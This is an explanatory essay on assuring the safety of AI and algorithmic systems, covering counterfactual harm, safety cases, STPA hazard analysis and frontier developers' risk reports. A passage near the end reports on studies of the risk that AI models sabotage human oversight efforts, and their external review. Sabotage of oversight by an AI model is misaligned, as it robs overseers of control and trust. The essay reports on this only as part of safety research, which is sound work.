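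A court can also change what happens to people who are flagged. If they are offered support instead of being detained, a false positive does them little harm, and the difference between 20% and 5% matters much less. The identity does not account for this option, which may protect people more than any choice among the three rows.

### Harm compared with what?

Fairness criteria compare rates across groups, so they do not say whether a system harmed a particular person. For that, an analyst has to compare what happened to the person with what would have happened otherwise. Jonathan Richens and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). The analyst chooses a default action and uses a causal model to work out how the same person would have fared under it. The harm is

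E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))]

where *U* is the person's utility, a number for how well things turn out. If the person would have been no better off under the default, the harm is zero.

A definition of harm that compares each patient's outcome with what would have happened by default can distinguish treatments with the same success rate. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would survive without treatment. Drug 1 saves 30 of the other 50 and hurts nobody, so 80 survive. Drug 2 saves 40 of them but kills 10 patients who would have lived, so 80 survive. If no treatment is the default, drug 1 harms nobody and drug 2 harms 10 patients. The two drugs would count as equally safe under a limit on the death rate.

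A clinical trial cannot determine exactly how many patients a drug harms, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, the drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients, meaning that they die with it but would have survived without it. A more precise figure requires assumptions about how the drug works.

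*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility instead of a default action. Like the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, this definition requires that the outcome's utility is below the default and that there was a better alternative.

An example from Richens and colleagues shows how much depends on the baseline. Alice could give Bob her golf clubs but keeps them. Suppose Bob's utility is 0.6 without the clubs and 0.8 with them.

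| Definition | Baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | Alice keeps the clubs | No harm |
| Default action | Alice gives Bob the clubs | Harm of 0.2 |
| Default utility | 0.6 | No harm |
| Default utility | 0.7 | Harm |

Richens and colleagues think it more natural to say that Alice failed to benefit Bob. If she had promised him the clubs, many people would disagree. The promise changes what Bob is entitled to expect but not his utility in either case, so it can enter the calculation only through the baseline.

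The two definitions can also differ on causes. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an officer's decision determines which of two shooters kills a soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so under their definition the officer did no harm. They object that the officer can count as harming the soldier under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because it lets an analyst change the officer's decision while still assuming that the other shooter does not fire.

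However, judging harm only against what would otherwise have happened can excuse too much. Suppose a care-management algorithm rejects a very sick patient, and the hospital would otherwise have bought a rival product that would also have rejected her. If the rival product is the default, the algorithm did not harm her, and its vendor could use the same defence for every patient whom both products reject. If the default is a doctor who would have admitted her, the algorithm harmed her. The causal model can predict the outcome under each default, but people have to decide which default the hospital owed her.

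## How is a proof joined to evidence about people and organisations?

Once a hospital has decided what it owes its patients, it must still show that its dosing program meets that standard on a real ward. A proof can support part of this claim, but the rest depends on tests, records and the judgement of people who know the ward. Engineers in several high-risk industries combine all of these in a safety case.

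### What a safety case contains

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely cited definition from a UK defence standard, which describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The regulator sets the goals, and the operator has to argue that it meets them.

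For the dosing program, the main claim might be that using it on this ward does not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of overdose. The table breaks this claim into parts.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program never recommends more than 400 mg, or more than 5 mg per kilogram of the weight entered | Proof |
| The ward runs the version that the proof covers | Comparison of the installed file with the verified one |
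| The weight entered is the patient's true weight in kilograms | Audit of a sample of doses |
| Nurses give each recommended dose once, to the right patient | Observation on day and night shifts |
| The limits are safe for every kind of patient on the ward | Clinical trials and a pharmacologist's judgement |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by the hospital, after hearing patients and staff |

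The theorem proves only the claim in the top row, and a patient can still receive too high a dose if one of the other claims is false.

### Why the assumptions matter more than the proof

Let *A* be the statement that everything the proof assumes is true. Harm can occur whether *A* is true or false, so

P(harm) = P(harm | *A*) P(*A*) + P(harm | not *A*) P(not *A*)

No probability is greater than 1, so replacing P(*A*) and P(harm | not *A*) with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. This gives

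P(harm) ≤ P(harm | *A*) + P(not *A*)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of an overdose to one in a million per dose if *A* holds, and the hospital is 99% confident that *A* holds. The hospital can then promise only that the chance of an overdose is at most 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. The table compares two ways to improve on this bound.

| | Chance of harm if *A* holds | Chance that *A* fails | Bound on harm |
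|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| Proof a thousand times tighter | 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| Assumptions ten times more reliable | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |

Even a proof that harm is impossible under *A* would leave the bound at 1%. The hospital gains far more from monitoring the assumptions. For example, it could connect the scales to the program and have the program withhold its recommendation if the typed weight looked wrong. Suppose this check catches 90% of the failures of *A*. Nurses then use the paper chart, and 1 in 100 of those cases leads to an overdose. The missed failures contribute 0.1% to the bound and the paper chart contributes 0.009%, so the total is about 0.11%. False alarms would add a little more, because nurses would use the chart in those cases too.

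The bound is often pessimistic because many false assumptions do no harm. If only one in 20 failures of *A* led to an overdose, the true risk would be about 0.05% instead of 1%. But the hospital would need evidence for that figure, because some failures are much worse. Entering the weight in pounds, for example, causes an overdose in every patient under 80 kg with normal kidneys.

### Can anyone put a number on the assumptions?

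The 1% can mean two things. It may be the share of doses for which someone enters the wrong weight, which the hospital can measure. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 audited doses without a wrong weight give a 95% upper bound of 1%. It may also be the degree of doubt about a single fact, such as whether the limits are right for newborns. That doubt concerns all newborns at once, and it can't be estimated from repeated trials because there are none.

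Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, 95% confidence in the next one is reasonable. Confidence in a safety case is harder to justify, because a forecaster has a long record and the developer of a new kind of system has none.

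Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of an argument that an AI model cannot help with cyberattacks. This part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. With 50 components, each would need 99.9%. The researchers expect such figures to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, but they found that trying to estimate them can improve the argument. Independent arguments for the same claim would help. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time, unless they share a weakness such as the same faulty scales.

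Another proposal is to ask several language models to act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Leveson's objection that such probabilities are unknowable is strongest where there are no past cases. It is much weaker for typed weights, which a hospital can check every week. It is probably sensible to measure the assumptions that can be measured and state the others in words, because a made-up figure of 99% would determine the whole bound.

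### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The bound covers only the assumptions that someone has identified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Leveson and John Thomas, is a method for finding the others. It treats safety as an emergent property and looks for ways in which people, software and organisations can fail to control a process. Applied to the dosing program, with a nurse as operator and a ward manager above the nurse, it proceeds as follows:

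1. *Losses.* The analysts list the outcomes that the people involved want to prevent. Here the loss is injury to a patient from a wrong dose.
2. *Hazards.* They draw the system boundary around what the hospital controls and list the dangerous states inside it. One is that a nurse is about to give a dose above the patient's true limit.
3. *Control structure.* They draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The manager sets the rules for checking doses and receives incident reports. The nurse gives the doses, and sees the program's recommendation and the patient's condition.
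4. *Unsafe control actions.* For each action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to mistime it, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
5. *Causal scenarios.* They work out why someone might act in that way, and write requirements to prevent it.

Step 4 might produce the following table.

| | Nurse gives the recommended dose | Manager requires a second nurse to check each dose |
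|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The patient misses a dose they need | Nobody notices that the new scales show pounds |
| Taken in the wrong situation | The dose is based on a weight in pounds | The only other nurse is busy with an emergency, so an urgent dose comes late |
| Mistimed | The previous dose is not yet on record | The rule starts weeks after the first overdose |
| Wrong duration | An infusion runs too long | The manager drops the rule after a quiet month |

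In the last entry in the manager's column, the manager concludes from the absence of incident reports that the program is accurate, and drops the check. But nurses report only the overdoses they notice, and a dose based on pounds looks like any other recommendation. Nobody has acted carelessly and the program has worked as proved, but the manager lacks the information that would show the problem.

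One resulting requirement is for a pharmacist to weigh 20 patients a week separately, compare the results with the weights that nurses entered, and send the comparison to the manager. After 15 weeks this would supply the 300 audited doses from the earlier calculation, so the analysis provides both an assumption of the proof and a way to monitor it.

### A warning system for newborns

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a tool that gives early warning of infection in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The first is a simple statistical model from the Netherlands that predicts late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before doctors suspect it. A clinician decides what to do.

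An audit of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and fairness even though the system could still contribute to a baby's death. A clinician might trust a wrong alert, or misunderstand why it sounded and order the wrong test. The cause could be the training data, the model, the clinician's understanding, or a combination of these, and each calls for a different remedy. Hospital policy also matters, because if doctors must follow the alert, it in effect controls what they do, although its designers meant it only as advice.

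Across the three cases, Rismani and colleagues identified a kind of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which a developer retrains or extends a model and the safeguards no longer fit what the model can do. A proof about the old version would likewise no longer fit the new one.

The study does not estimate how often a clinician would misread an alert or how many babies that would harm. Its main sources for this system were a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper, so the scenarios were plausible, but nobody had observed them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values, and that a diagram of controllers and feedback poorly describes decisions colleagues make together. They suggest that several different analysts do the analysis and compare their lists.

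There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if discovered early, would probably have led to fixes preventing at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, and it concerns outages, which are easier to recognise than a missed diagnosis in a baby.

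### Joining ethical, social and technical claims

An STPA produces a list of requirements, and someone still has to argue that meeting them is enough. Habli and colleagues offer a template for such an argument, which they call BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level is an ethical argument covering benefit, harm, human autonomy and justice. The middle level covers the whole system in its setting, and the lowest covers the AI models, whether built for one purpose or for general use. A proof about a neural network belongs at the lowest level, as evidence that the model meets requirements derived from the levels above.

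The justice argument has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed. It must rule out arrangements in which one group bears a risk without benefiting. The care-management algorithm that favoured healthier White patients would have been hard to justify under this requirement, however accurately it predicted cost.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between levels with a system that learns how to treat sepsis in intensive care. A sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can injure the patient. The learned policy recommended such a change in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the team added a penalty for large changes, gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and retrained it, the policy recommended such a change in 8% of cases.

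This shows how a clinical hazard can be written as a term in a loss function. However, the 8% rate is still almost three times the clinicians' rate. The evaluation used records of past patients, so it does not show that patients would do better under the new policy. In the template, the system and ethical arguments cover whether 8% is acceptable.

Evidence can also show that a formal rule is wrong. Hospital procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug in intensive care. Habli and colleagues describe a study of actual practice, which found that in an emergency doctors may tell nurses to give the drug before the prescription is written. A runtime monitor that enforced **G**(*give drug* → **O** *prescription*) would follow the procedure exactly but could delay urgent treatment.

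The template does not show that any particular system is safe, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real systems. An argument this large is also difficult to keep up to date when developers change a system every week.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao proposes automating some of that work. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record that lists the property, how it was measured, the value and the conditions, and links to the exact file it concerns. Rules then calculate how combining components affects these values, and software blocks any release that breaks the safety policy.

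In Zhao's illustration, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software calculates a new value:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80)/10,000 = 0.92

This is right for the collection as a whole, but the calculation doesn't account for what people ask. If half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the accuracy of the material they receive is only 0.875. Zhao's design partly makes up for this by monitoring the chatbot in use. In the illustration, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, above the 4% limit, so the software restores the previous version.

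Another rule gives a combination of two models the lower of their robustness scores, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 get a combined score of 0.6. Zhao calls this rule conservative but does not prove that it is. If the two models never fail on the same input, both are right on only 40% of inputs, and the combination may be wrong on the other 60%.

For questions of value, Zhao suggests that an expert review the system and digitally sign the result, and that the software block its release without the signature. The record would then show who approved the system, but not whether that person had enough time for the review or was free to refuse.

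### Harm along the supply chain

Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) would draw the system boundary much wider. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review for the British engineering safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, they examined 333 sources on infrastructure, workers and the environment, and found that measurable safety improvements often come with new harms to other people. For example, a camera system may protect workers on a dangerous site but rely on training images that poorly paid workers elsewhere labelled under exploitative conditions.

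Coldicutt and colleagues call for "end-to-end" assurance that covers the data, labour and natural resources behind a system as well as its later effects. A safety case for a camera system that covered only the site where it is used would leave out the people who labelled the images. They regard opaque supply chains as a structural barrier, because a buyer often cannot find out who did this work.

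The search took 20 days, and the sources include news reports and social media posts as well as peer-reviewed research. The review is good evidence that such harms occur, but it does not establish how common they are. It also does not settle how to weigh an injury prevented on the site against harm to a worker in another country. Under the BIG template, someone would at least have to defend that choice.

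### Safety cases from frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have only begun to write such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that these developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still describe the debate as "nascent".

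In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case for a model". Anthropic called the document a risk report because it did not argue that the company had achieved a level of risk set in advance, as a full safety case would need to do.

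In February 2026 Anthropic issued its first Risk Report under a new version of its safety policy. In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support that claim. This does not mean that the risk is high. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the model Claude Opus 4.6, was more favourable and found the evidence generally clear.

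The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has sections on risk reports and external review. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on an earlier version, objects that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Such a framework describes how a company manages risk, whereas a safety case must argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that internal councils at Google DeepMind review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

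Public documents also don't fully show who controls how a model is used. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined developers' published frameworks, other public documents and existing laws into a description of a typical company. The description included someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could restrict it. The companies may have someone with the power to restrict use, but outsiders cannot check.

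Arguments of this kind mostly concern what a model could do in any setting, such as help with a cyberattack. A hospital that wants to use the same model to advise patients would still have to write its own safety case.

### Confirmation bias and open doubts

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, which warned that safety cases, as these arguments are called, can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. They also report critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work, and that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible.

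Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside challengers look for flaws in the argument. Each suspected flaw is a "defeater", a reason why a claim might be false. The developer has to rebut it, change the system or openly accept the remaining doubt. On the ward, one defeater would be "the scales may show pounds". Barrett and colleagues would rank defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how much they would weaken the case and how much work they would take to resolve. This one should rank near the top because someone can settle it by looking at the scales.

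*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case that lists its own defeaters (reasons its argument might fail) and leaves some unresolved. One is that an AI system may use strategies no human would, so comparing its abilities with a person's may understate the risk. Readers can start their criticism from a published list like this, although it contains only the doubts that someone thought of. External reviewers can add others, as METR did, but they depend on the developer for much of their information and can't stop a release unless a law or the company's own rules give them that power.
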